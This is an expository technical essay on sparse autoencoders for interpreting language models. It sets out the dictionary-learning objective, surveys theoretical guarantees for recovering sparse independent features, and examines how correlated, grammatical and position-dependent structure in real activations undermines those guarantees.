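# Which concepts a sparse autoencoder can extract, and why models of sparse, independent features do not settle it

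## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning and what it means to recover a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can inspect. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to understand neural networks by studying their internal workings as well as their outputs. The mathematics is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

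A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of a small model whose activations have 512 entries, or neurons. A single neuron usually doesn't stand for one concept. For example, one neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

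### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the unit is instead a direction in activation space, which a network uses to represent a property of its input (a "feature", for the moment). In the formulation that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made popular, each feature has a direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the activation has to be a linear function of their strengths.

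*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. The weak version has many supporting examples but is very hard to falsify. A representation can also look non-linear because researchers tested for the wrong features. The survey describes a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear classifiers for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. Classifiers for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at one layer.

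Superposition is the further claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present makes others appear faintly present too. This interference seldom does much harm if few features are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to check. In one case, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was usually absent, it stored extra features along directions that were no longer perpendicular. This shows that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in language models, and Elhage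 and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how their results would carry over to real networks.

The number of features that superposition can store depends on how they are read out. Suppose m features exist and at most k are present in any one text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that, by classical results, all the feature strengths can be recovered from about k·log(m/k) dimensions if the decoding procedure can be arbitrarily complex. They prove that if a single dot product must read each feature to within a fixed error, the required number of dimensions grows roughly with k². On the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. In both cases the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, but an activation may carry features that no one-step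 linear readout can extract.

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, then finding that set from the activations alone is a dictionary learning problem. Bricken and colleagues drew this conclusion, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations.

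### The objective

In the notation of Dorrell (2026), whose *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* studies what follows from it, dictionary learning means choosing W, b and a code z for every activation x so as to minimise

mean of ‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, subject to z ≥ 0 and unit-norm columns of W.

The columns of W are the dictionary vectors. The code z has one entry per latent, and a latent is on when its entry is above zero. All activations share W and the bias b, while each activation has its own z.

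The squared term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the activation and the sum that approximates it. The residual is whatever the sum misses. The other term is the L1 penalty. Because no entry of z is negative, ‖z‖₁ is the total of the code's values. It is a workable substitute for L0, the number of latents that are on, since finding the code with the fewest active latents is intractable in general. The coefficient λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller total.

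To illustrate, suppose activations are two-dimensional, with the horizontal axis representing "text in French" and the vertical axis "legal text". Three activations occur equally often: (3, 0) for French text that isn't legal, (0, 4) for legal text that isn't French, and (3, 4) for French legal text. We hold b at zero and set λ = 0.1.

With two dictionary vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code (3, 4) reconstructs French legal text perfectly, at a penalty of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The code (2.9, 3.9) has an error of 0.02 and a penalty of 1.36, for a total of 1.38, which is the lowest possible. Each value in this code is below the true one by exactly λ, because of the factor of 2 in the objective. The L1 penalty therefore shrinks the values of latents that are on as well as switching others off.

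Now suppose the dictionary has a third vector, (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the French legal activation. That activation is 5 units from the origin, so using the new latent alone, with a value of 4.9, gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.98, for a total of 0.99. The average loss over the three activations falls from 0.92 to 0.79, and with the bias at zero no dictionary of three vectors can do better. Although two properties generated the data, the best three-latent dictionary has a latent for their combination. The latent with vector (1, 0) is now on for French text only when the text isn't legal.

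Without the unit-norm constraint, one could replace (0.6, 0.8) with (6, 8), cut the code from 4.9 to 0.49, and get the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. Repeating this would make the penalty meaningless. The non-negativity constraint means that a latent can add its direction but never subtract it. The three vectors above could not reconstruct an activation at (−3, −4) unless the dictionary gained a vector pointing the other way or the bias changed. This constraint expresses the assumption that a component of the world is either present to some degree or absent. Dorrell treats it as common but optional.

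### The encoder

Strictly speaking, dictionary learning solves an optimisation problem to find z for each activation. An SAE instead computes z in one step, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts W_enc and b_enc along with the dictionary. Each latent has two vectors, a row of W_enc that determines when it is on and a dictionary vector that it adds to the reconstruction, and the two need not match. In the three-latent example, one latent can have the dictionary vector (1, 0) and the encoder row (1, −0.8). With an encoder bias of −0.1, it produces 2.9 for French non-legal text and zero for the other two activations, which are the values at the optimum.

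Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for computing the code in a single pass. This method scales to billions of activations, and a stronger solver might recover structure that the language model itself cannot use. However, a single pass can yield a worse code than solving the problem properly, a loss known as the amortisation gap.

Two other encoders are widely used, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the ReLU version. TopK keeps the k largest non-negative values and sets the rest to zero, which caps L0 at k and makes the penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

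### Three things called a feature

Researchers use "feature" for at least three different things, and a lot of confusion about SAEs comes from switching between them. A concept is something a person can name, such as "dog" or "text in French", and it exists independently of any network. A source is an underlying component that a theory assumes helped produce the activation, and it may not exist. A latent is a unit of the trained SAE.

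It is easy to conflate concepts with sources. *Toy Models of Superposition* considered three working definitions of "feature" without settling on any of them. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, independent of any language model, which is close to a concept. They then assume that activations are sums of features, which makes a feature a source. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) introduces sparse coding as assuming that "latent variables (the concepts)" produce the data. Equating those variables with concepts is a substantial empirical claim. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description, though they thought that finding similar features in different models was evidence for the former.

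To assess recovery, we compare a latent with a source, or with a concept standing in for one, by direction or by activity. Cosine similarity compares directions. It is 1 when the latent's dictionary vector and the source's direction coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. To compare activity, we can use the Pearson correlation between the latent's values and the source's strengths over many inputs, or F1, which uses only whether each is on or off. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the source is present when the latent is on) and recall (how often the latent is on when the source is present). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, define the two kinds of recovery with cosine similarity and F1. When matching latents between SAEs, they use a default cut-off of 0.7 for both cosine similarity and correlation.

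Direction and activity can disagree badly. Take "French" in the example above and the latent with vector (1, 0):

| Measure of recovery | Two-latent dictionary | Three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who compared only directions would conclude that both dictionaries had recovered "French", even though using the larger one to flag French text would miss half of it. Similar gaps occur in real SAEs, where they are called feature splitting and feature absorption.

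The true sources in a language model are unknown, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that only synthetic data come with a known dictionary. With synthetic data, researchers can count the sources an SAE recovers, and the result can be very sensitive to settings. In one experiment they report, with 128 sources and a required alignment of 0.9, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the sources at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. With real activations, researchers have to use human labels or a second SAE for comparison. A high F1 against a human label is evidence that a latent tracks a concept, but it does not show whether the network builds its activations out of that concept.

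### What would count as an answer

What must be true of a concept for training to give it its own latent, active exactly when the concept is present? The literature contains three kinds of answer, which differ in their assumptions and in what they can establish.

An empirical test requires the fewest assumptions. Researchers train an SAE, search its latents for the best match to a labelled concept, and check the match on held-out data. Peng and colleagues do this with place names, species and the opening letters of words. A success applies only to the network, layer and dictionary size tested. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues observe, it may come from the chosen activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder.

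Conditions that every optimum must satisfy remove some of that ambiguity. If no small change can improve a dictionary and its codes, certain relations must hold between the latents, whatever process produced the data. For example, Dorrell shows that an optimal latent never turns on only while another is on. If giving a concept its own latent would break such a rule, the concept's absence from a well-trained dictionary reflects the objective and is not evidence that the network lacks the concept. These conditions can rule out a latent but can't ensure that one appears, and Dorrell's apply to the bare objective above, without any particular encoder.

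Only a proof based on a model of the data can guarantee in advance that dictionary learning will succeed. The proof starts from the assumption that sources of a certain kind generated the activations, and shows that dictionary learning recovers them. The sources are then called identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely, up to order and scale. For example, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that sparse coding can recover individual sources from tangled representations if the sources are sparse and the matrix that mixes them satisfies a "spark" condition, meaning that no small set of its columns is linearly dependent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs meet requirements like this. Some assumption about the sources is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two sources always occur together,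 no objective based on reconstructing the activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

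## Recovery guarantees for data made of sparse, independent features

Proving that dictionary learning recovers the sources requires solving two problems. The first is to find the code for a given activation when the dictionary is known. Mathematicians have solved much of this problem without assuming anything about which sources occur together. The second is to find both the dictionary and the codes from activations alone, and here they usually assume that the sources are independent.

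An impossibility result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* shows that training can yield the same dictionary every time and still leave the codes undetermined. This happens when the dictionary is badly conditioned, so that very different codes give almost the same activation.

### Finding the code with the dictionary in hand

Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero. If they are the feature directions, adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the activation unchanged. The codes (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) therefore produce the same activation, and only a preference for sparsity selects the second. The question is how sparse the true code must be for that preference to guarantee its recovery.

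The simplest guarantee uses mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different unit-length dictionary vectors. In 2003 Donoho and Elad proved that if a code reproduces an activation exactly with k active latents, where k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, then every other exact code has more active latents. Under the same condition, minimising the L1 penalty over exact codes finds this sparsest code.

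The uniqueness part has a short proof. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active latents, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and the dictionary maps it to zero. We can rescale the difference so that its largest entry in absolute value is 1. The dictionary vector for that entry then cancels with a weighted sum of at most 2k − 1 others, whose weights are at most 1 in absolute value. Taking the dot product with that vector gives 1 ≤ (2k − 1)μ, so k is at least (1 + 1/μ)/2. Two such codes therefore can't exist when k is smaller than this.

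A dictionary of 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions has 32 vectors per dimension. By the Welch bound, μ is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) for m unit vectors in d dimensions, which is about 0.0355 here. Then (1 + 1/μ)/2 is at most about 14.6, so even the best possible dictionary of this size has a guarantee only up to 14 active latents. A single pair of vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 would reduce that to one.

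Trained SAEs are far outside this range. For 66,000 latents on Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2,304-dimensional activations, the same calculation gives a limit of 24 active latents. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE of that size in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. It had an average of 309 active latents, and the six SAEs they compared it with averaged between 305 and 469.

Those codes may still be unambiguous, because the coherence bound is a worst-case bound. It covers every combination of k latents and depends only on the worst pair of vectors. It also ignores non-negativity. For the three vectors in the plane, μ is 0.5 and the bound allows one active latent, but two can still be recovered if codes can't be negative. In a large dictionary, μ can't be much below 1/√d, so the bound can't be much above √d/2. Garg and colleagues found the same square-root relation for one-step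 linear readouts.

Restricted isometry is a condition on groups of dictionary vectors instead of pairs. The constant δₖ is the smallest number such that, for every code z with at most k non-zero entries, ‖Wz‖² lies between (1 − δₖ)‖z‖² and (1 + δₖ)‖z‖². A small δₖ means that any k dictionary vectors behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two codes with k active latents can give the same activation. In 2008 Candès showed that if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, minimising the L1 norm recovers the code, and noise in the activation causes an error at most proportional to the noise. Random dictionaries satisfy this condition in roughly k·log(m/k) dimensions, far fewer than guarantees based on coherence require. But a trained dictionary isn't random, and computing δₖ for a given large dictionary is intractable in general.

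A weaker guarantee covers most codes instead of all of them. Candès and Plan proved in 2009 that if the dictionary vectors are spread evenly and have modest coherence, minimising L1 recovers nearly all codes with up to a constant times d/log m active latents. In the example, d/log m is about 76, although the constant may be well below 1. Randomness first enters the theory here, because the result assumes that the active latents are chosen uniformly at random and that each has a random sign. Topics in real text aren't distributed that way, and a non-negative code has no random signs.

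### Finding the dictionary as well

There is more ambiguity when the dictionary is unknown. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) note in the first version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that the same activations can have several sparse factorisations. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give a general method for ruling this out. If two models produce exactly the same distribution of activations, then under fairly mild conditions some transformation turns the sources of one model into the sources of the other. This transformation must respect the assumptions about how sources are distributed and how they combine into an activation. If only changes of order and scale respect both sets of assumptions, the sources are identifiable.

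The guarantee for dictionary learning assumes that at most s sources are on at a time, that every combination of up to s sources can occur, and that their strengths vary continuously. It also assumes that the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, exceeds 2s, and that activations are linear in the sources. This linearity forces the transformation to be linear. The transformation is also invertible and maps every code with at most s nonzero entries to another such code, so it must send every set of s axes to another set of s axes. The sets that contain a given axis have only that axis in common, so their images must also have just one axis in common. Each source therefore maps to a single source.

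This proof doesn't require the sources to be independent. "French" and "legal" could be strongly correlated, as long as each sometimes occurs without the other. It does require that every source appear in some combinations that have nothing else in common. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", all the combinations that contain "dog" also have "animal" in common, and this argument can't separate the two.

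Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't require sparse sources, but it needs at least as many dimensions as sources. In Squires and Ravikumar's framework, assuming only that the mixing is linear determines the sources up to an invertible matrix. Requiring the sources to be independent and have unit variance narrows the possible transformations to rotations and reflections. If at most one source is Gaussian, the only remaining ambiguity is the sources' labels and signs, because two different weighted sums that share a non-Gaussian source can't be independent. This last step, which goes back to Comon in 1994, depends entirely on independence. *Complete or Sparse* has a related result for neurons. If there are exactly enough neurons for the sources, activations are non-negative and energy is constrained, the best arrangement gives each neuron one source.

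The sparsity theorem also has a practical weakness, because it fixes the number of sources in advance. In the earlier example, the best three-latent dictionary for French and legal text had a vector for their combination because it had one more vector than there were sources. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking after training whether the dictionary's spark exceeds 2s. Computing the spark is intractable, so they point to lower bounds based on coherence. An SAE with 309 active latents in 2,304 dimensions is bound to fail that check, since coherence can't certify more than 24 active latents. A dictionary that passed would be unique only among models of the assumed kind. If no such model fits the activations, the theorem does not apply, and Squires and Ravikumar list that case as unresolved.

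Their results also assume we know the distribution of activations exactly. The classical theorems cover finite samples, and they differ in how much they rely on randomness to reduce the number of samples needed.

Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that sparse codes can determine the dictionary even when the sources are correlated. They assumed k-sparse codes, a dictionary that gives different activations for different k-sparse codes, and enough samples in general position from the possible sets of active sources. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the samples with k-sparse codes must then be the true one, up to order and scale. The proof uses sparsity in a combinatorial argument much like the one about axes. It requires a lot of data, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. With 24,576 sources and 14 active at a time, there are about 3 × 10⁵⁰ possible sets, whereas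 Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations.

Gribonval and Schnass (2010) reduced the number of samples needed to roughly K·log K for K sources, using a random model in which each source switches on independently and takes a Gaussian value when on. They showed that a sufficiently incoherent dictionary is, with high probability, a local minimum of the L1 objective. The proof examines how a small change to the dictionary affects this objective, and independence makes the correlations between one source and the others average out. Their result for this model covers only dictionaries with as many vectors as dimensions, so it excludes superposition. Other minima can also exist, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find this one.

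In 2015, Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra proved that an algorithm using simple updates that a neural network could carry out converges quickly to a close approximation of the true dictionary, given a good enough starting point. They also showed how to find such a starting point efficiently. The number of active sources can be up to about √d divided by a logarithmic factor. The sources don't have to be fully independent, but all must be about equally common, and any two must occur together about as rarely as independent ones would. Each source's value must also average zero when the source is active. Under these conditions, the contributions of the other sources nearly cancel in the average update for one dictionary vector, so the update moves that vector towards the true direction. Non-negative sources violate the zero-average condition, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the SAE setting.

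### Guarantees that assume one source at a time

Two analyses written specifically for SAEs assume that features are extremely sparse, not just sparse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, consider a ReLU SAE with no bias and no L1 penalty, whose encoder rows are the same as its dictionary vectors. The sources are independent and identically distributed, and each is off with probability S. Because the sources are independent, the chance that two given sources are both on is (1 − S)², so inputs with two sources on become negligible compared with inputs with one as S approaches 1. The loss then reduces to the error on inputs with one source on.

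They also assume that no two source directions have a positive dot product. When only one source is active, the encoder row that matches it responds fully, and rows that match other sources give zero or less, which ReLU turns into zero. The true dictionary therefore perfectly reconstructs any input with a single active source.

Cui and colleagues state that the SAE then recovers the sources for arbitrary inputs, but this doesn't follow, and one of their own examples contradicts it. The example uses the three vectors 120 degrees apart, with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE's latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. They call such failures feature shrinking and feature vanishing, and present them as evidence that recovery fails unless sources are extremely sparse.

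They also claim that when the source directions form regular figures like this triangle, the true dictionary is optimal at any level of sparsity. The proof covers only the average residual, which isn't enough. If two of the three sources are on at strength 1, each matching latent has a value of 0.5, and the SAE reconstructs only half the activation. Making all the weights slightly larger reduces this error and barely increases the error when only one source is on, so the true dictionary is not optimal.

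The condition on dot products is also very restrictive. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy it, which is 1,536 in 768 dimensions. Cui and colleagues tested SAEs on 200 synthetic sources in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so their theorem can't apply to this test. The test does support the broader point about sparsity, because latents responded to fewer sources on average as the sources became sparser. They also gave more weight in the loss to dimensions that seemed to mix fewer sources. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The increase is evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but it can't show that they recovered the model's true sources, because those sources aren't known.

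Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the approach to SAEs with separate encoders and to related methods, such as transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from another's. For an SAE, their approximate loss is

sum over sources i of Mᵢ‖wᵢ − W·σ(W_enc wᵢ)‖²,

where wᵢ is the direction of source i, σ is the encoder's nonlinearity and Mᵢ reflects how common and how strong the source is. The true loss equals this sum multiplied by 1 − S, plus a remainder of order (1 − S)². The remainder is that small only if sources seldom occur together. The assumptions that Tang and colleagues list fix how often each source is off and don't mention independence, but two sources that always occurred together would contribute to the leading term and break the approximation.

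Tang and colleagues regard the approximation as effectively exact for real networks, because S is close to 1 there. But its accuracy depends on how many sources are on at a time. Suppose 24,576 independent sources each have the same chance of being on, and an average of 14 are on. Each source is then off 99.94% of the time, yet only about one input in 86,000 has exactly one source on, and nearly all the others have several. For nearly all inputs with any source on to have exactly one, the average number on must be well below one, which means that most inputs have none.

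Neither analysis penalizes active latents, so an SAE with a ReLU encoder can reconstruct the data perfectly without finding the sources. For example, an SAE with two latents for every axis of the activation space, one pointing each way, reconstructs every activation perfectly whatever the sources are, and still does so if we rotate all its vectors together. This contradicts the uniqueness theorem of Cui and colleagues when the sources are, for example, four directions at right angles in a plane. Their proof works through the case of two perpendicular sources and asserts the other cases without argument. Low reconstruction error identifies sources only if something also limits the number of active latents. A TopK encoder with k = 1 sets such a limit. Because it can use only one latent at a time, it can reconstruct a lone source only if some dictionary vector points along that source.

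Even then, training may not reach that solution. Tang and colleagues describe a Top-1 SAE with two latents and two sources in which the first latent has the larger response to both sources, so the second is never active and is called dead. Suppose the sources are equally common and have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first latent minimizes the error by adding the average, (0.8, 0.4), for both, which leaves a squared error of 0.2 on each. Two working latents would leave no error. But no small change to the encoder gives the second latent the larger response to either source, so its weights get no gradient and the SAE is stuck in a spurious minimum. Restarting dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues did, is one way to escape. Tang and colleagues call one latent's response to several sources "feature absorption", a term that elsewhere means a different failure.

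### A guarantee for a training procedure

Chen and colleagues went further and proved that a particular training procedure, bias adaptation, recovers the sources. A latent that matches a source perfectly is on exactly as often as the source, so forcing a latent to be on at the right rate might help it match the source. Bias adaptation lowers a latent's encoder bias when the latent is on more often than a target rate, and raises it when the latent is almost never on. Gradient descent trains the other weights.

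The paper tested this on synthetic data with three sources active in each input, varying the target rate p and the number of dimensions d. Latents recovered the sources when p fell in a band that started near the source's frequency f, an effect the paper calls neuron resonance. With 128 sources, the band was wide at the higher values of d tested. With 65,536 sources in far fewer dimensions, the band was narrow, and p had to be close to f.

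The theorem explains this pattern. It assumes that the source directions have independent Gaussian entries. In its simplified form, every input contains exactly s sources, chosen uniformly at random, with equal strengths. For large enough s, and up to logarithmic factors, every source gets a matching latent if p lies between f and the smaller of √f and d·f. The upper limit changes from one to the other when there are about d² sources, which is about 590,000 in 768 dimensions.

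Both sparsity and randomness matter in the proof. Few sources are active on each input, so a latent that happens to start out partly aligned with one source can respond to it without much interference. The other sources on each input are drawn at random, so their contributions behave like noise with no preferred direction, and repeated updates strengthen the alignment. If a second source usually appeared with the first, it would also pull the latent steadily towards itself.

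The theorem also requires many latents, a number that grows as n(1/p)ˢ, where n is the number of sources. The upper limits on p make this at least about n³ for s = 3, or 2 million latents for 128 sources. The resonance experiment with 128 sources used 512 latents. So the procedure works under much weaker conditions than the proof requires, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

Sources in real data aren't equally common, so Chen and colleagues also tried a version with several groups of latents, each with its own target rate. They used this version in the synthetic comparison with TopK mentioned earlier, in which half the inputs contained 3 of 128 sources and half contained 20. With target rates spread from 0.1% to 50%, it recovered every source at a required alignment of 0.9. With badly chosen rates, it recovered only 3.9% of them, far fewer than TopK did at any setting. Users don't need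 to know how frequent each source is, but the range of target rates has to include the sources' frequencies.

The results on language models are much less decisive. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B from six random starts, and counted the latents that had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9) in another run. The share was 0.37% for their method and 0.32% for TopK. If every run had recovered every source, each source would have a near-duplicate across runs, so there could be no more than about 240 sources. It seems far more likely that the SAEs failed to recover most sources, or that the activations don't consist of such sources. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than either method by most measures, though they have no comparable guarantee.

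### What the assumptions would mean for text

| Assumption | What it buys | What it would mean for text |
|---|---|---|
| Low coherence and few active latents | A unique sparse code for every combination, given the dictionary | Related concepts such as "French" and "Spanish" have almost perpendicular directions, and a token has only a handful of features |
| Spark above 2s, with every combination of up to s sources possible | A unique dictionary, even if sources are correlated | Any few concepts sometimes occur together without the rest, so "dog" sometimes occurs without "animal" |
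| Independent, non-Gaussian sources, no more numerous than dimensions | Recovery without sparsity | Knowing that a text is legal says nothing about whether it mentions a court, and there is no superposition |
| Active sources drawn at random | Recovery of most codes beyond the coherence limit, and of dictionaries from far fewer samples | A text's topic has no effect on which other concepts appear in it |
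| Sources about equally common | One update rule or firing rate that suits every latent | "Noun" is no more frequent than "Norwegian tax law" |
| Almost never two sources on at once | A loss that splits into a separate term for each source | A token can be French or legal, but hardly ever both, and most tokens are neither |
| No positive dot products between sources | A ReLU encoder that reads each lone source exactly | A model with 768-dimensional activations has at most 1,536 features, and similar concepts never have similar directions |

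## How language-model activations differ from the sparse, independent model

The model's assumptions of sparsity and linearity have some direct support. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) developed metrics that could distinguish sparse linear data from several other distributions. When applied to several language models, the metrics showed that sparse combinations of directions described the activations significantly better than they described control datasets. But the recovery proofs also need assumptions about how sources occur together, how common they are and what part of the activations they leave unexplained.

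### Features that occur together, or never do

A language model's sources are unknown, so the closest we can get to measuring how often they occur together is to measure it for an SAE's latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* fits an Ising model to the on/off patterns of an SAE's latents on Llama3.1-8B. The fit gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if they tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each one is and for the other latents. Independent latents would have couplings of zero, but some latents were strongly coupled and formed groups for temperature, colours and political bias. The latents are therefore dependent, but the dependence may not come from the text, because two latents can also exclude each other when the SAE has split one concept between them.

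Grammar is a clearer source of exclusion. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that an activation stores a sentence as fillers bound to roles. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" fills the subject role, "see" the verb role and "chef" the object role. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The pair is represented by the tensor product f ⊗ r, a grid of every entry of f times every entry of r. The activation is a linear transformation of the sum of the three grids, plus a constant.

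Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences of that form, with 77 occupations and five verbs, in three language models and three text-embedding models. It explained over 90% of the variance in each embedding model and over 60% in each language model.

Each filler-role pair adds a fixed vector, so the activation is still a sum of three directions out of a possible 159. But the pairs are far from independent, because a sentence whose subject is "actor" can't have any of the other 76 occupations as its subject. The directions are related as well. Before the linear transformation, the cosine similarity of two pairs' vectors is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles, so "chef as subject" is as close to "baker as subject" as "chef" is to "baker".

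This exclusion leaves the subject directions partly undetermined. Every sentence has exactly one subject, so adding the same vector to all 77 subject directions and subtracting it from the bias changes no activation. Reconstruction alone can therefore determine only the differences between subject directions. The sparsity theorem that Squires and Ravikumar describe avoids this problem because it assumes that every small combination of sources occurs, including sentences with no subject.

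The latents could still be active at the right times. To check, Zhang and McCoy measured how often the latent for a pair was more active on a sentence containing the pair than on one without it (50% by chance). SAEs they built from the fitted fillers and roles scored between 95% and almost 100%, so a good dictionary exists. TopK SAEs that had to find the pairs without labels scored between 73% and 98%, even though they reconstructed the activations better in five of the six models. Since the template determines which pairs can occur together, the experiment doesn't measure how strongly features depend on each other in ordinary text.

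### Feature hedging

Correlation clearly harms an SAE that has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this using single-latent SAEs and data with two sources, A and B. The sources had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and A was present in a quarter of inputs.

Ideally the latent would be on when A is present and add only A's direction. But squared error is lowest when it adds the average difference between activations with A and activations without A. This difference is A's direction plus some of B's. The amount of B's direction is B's frequency when A is present minus B's frequency when A is absent.

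| Relation between the sources | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | Amount of B that minimises error | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | A alone |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | A plus some of B |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | A plus some of B, or A alone if the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A minus some of B |

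Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. A higher L1 penalty helped only when the correlation was positive, because including B then makes the latent activate more often. In the other two cases, mixing doesn't increase the sparsity penalty.

When the SAE had two latents, it learned A and B correctly in both of the merely correlated cases. Hedging therefore requires both correlation and a shortage of latents. (If B occurs only with A, a second latent leads to feature absorption instead.)

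Chanin and colleagues argue that SAEs on language models almost certainly meet both conditions. They didn't measure the correlations, but they did test for hedging. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, adding the new ones should remove the borrowed components from them. They measured hedging by how far the old dictionary vectors moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the same figure for 64 random vectors.

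On Gemma-2-2b, with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but no SAE reached zero. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, as we would expect from hedging. The overall measure is less convincing, because random vectors are a weak comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any changes to the old ones will tend to lie in the high-variance directions, whether or not there is hedging.

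### Tokens that depend on earlier tokens

The SAE objective averages a loss over tokens and has no term linking one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) treats training as Bayesian inference, with the sparsity penalty as a prior over codes. Because the penalty is summed over tokens, the prior treats the codes as independent draws from a single distribution. Under this prior, the number of latents a token needs should not depend on its position in the text.

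They found that the statistics of activations in two language models change with position in the text. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of separate quantities needed to describe them, rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in comparison data they built to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also changed with position, which can't happen in stationary data.

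Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 tokens' activations. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of the variance on average.

Dependence between tokens does not change which dictionary is best, because the SAE's objective is the same whatever order the tokens' activations come in. Tokens that resemble their neighbours add less new information, so learning may take more text, but with enough text the best dictionary depends only on the overall distribution of activations.

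The growing number of concepts is a bigger problem, particularly for TopK, which uses the same number of latents, k, on the tenth token as on the thousandth. Lubana and colleagues prove that if k is no larger than the local dimension of the data, an SAE that reconstructs well must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. An L1 penalty instead lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

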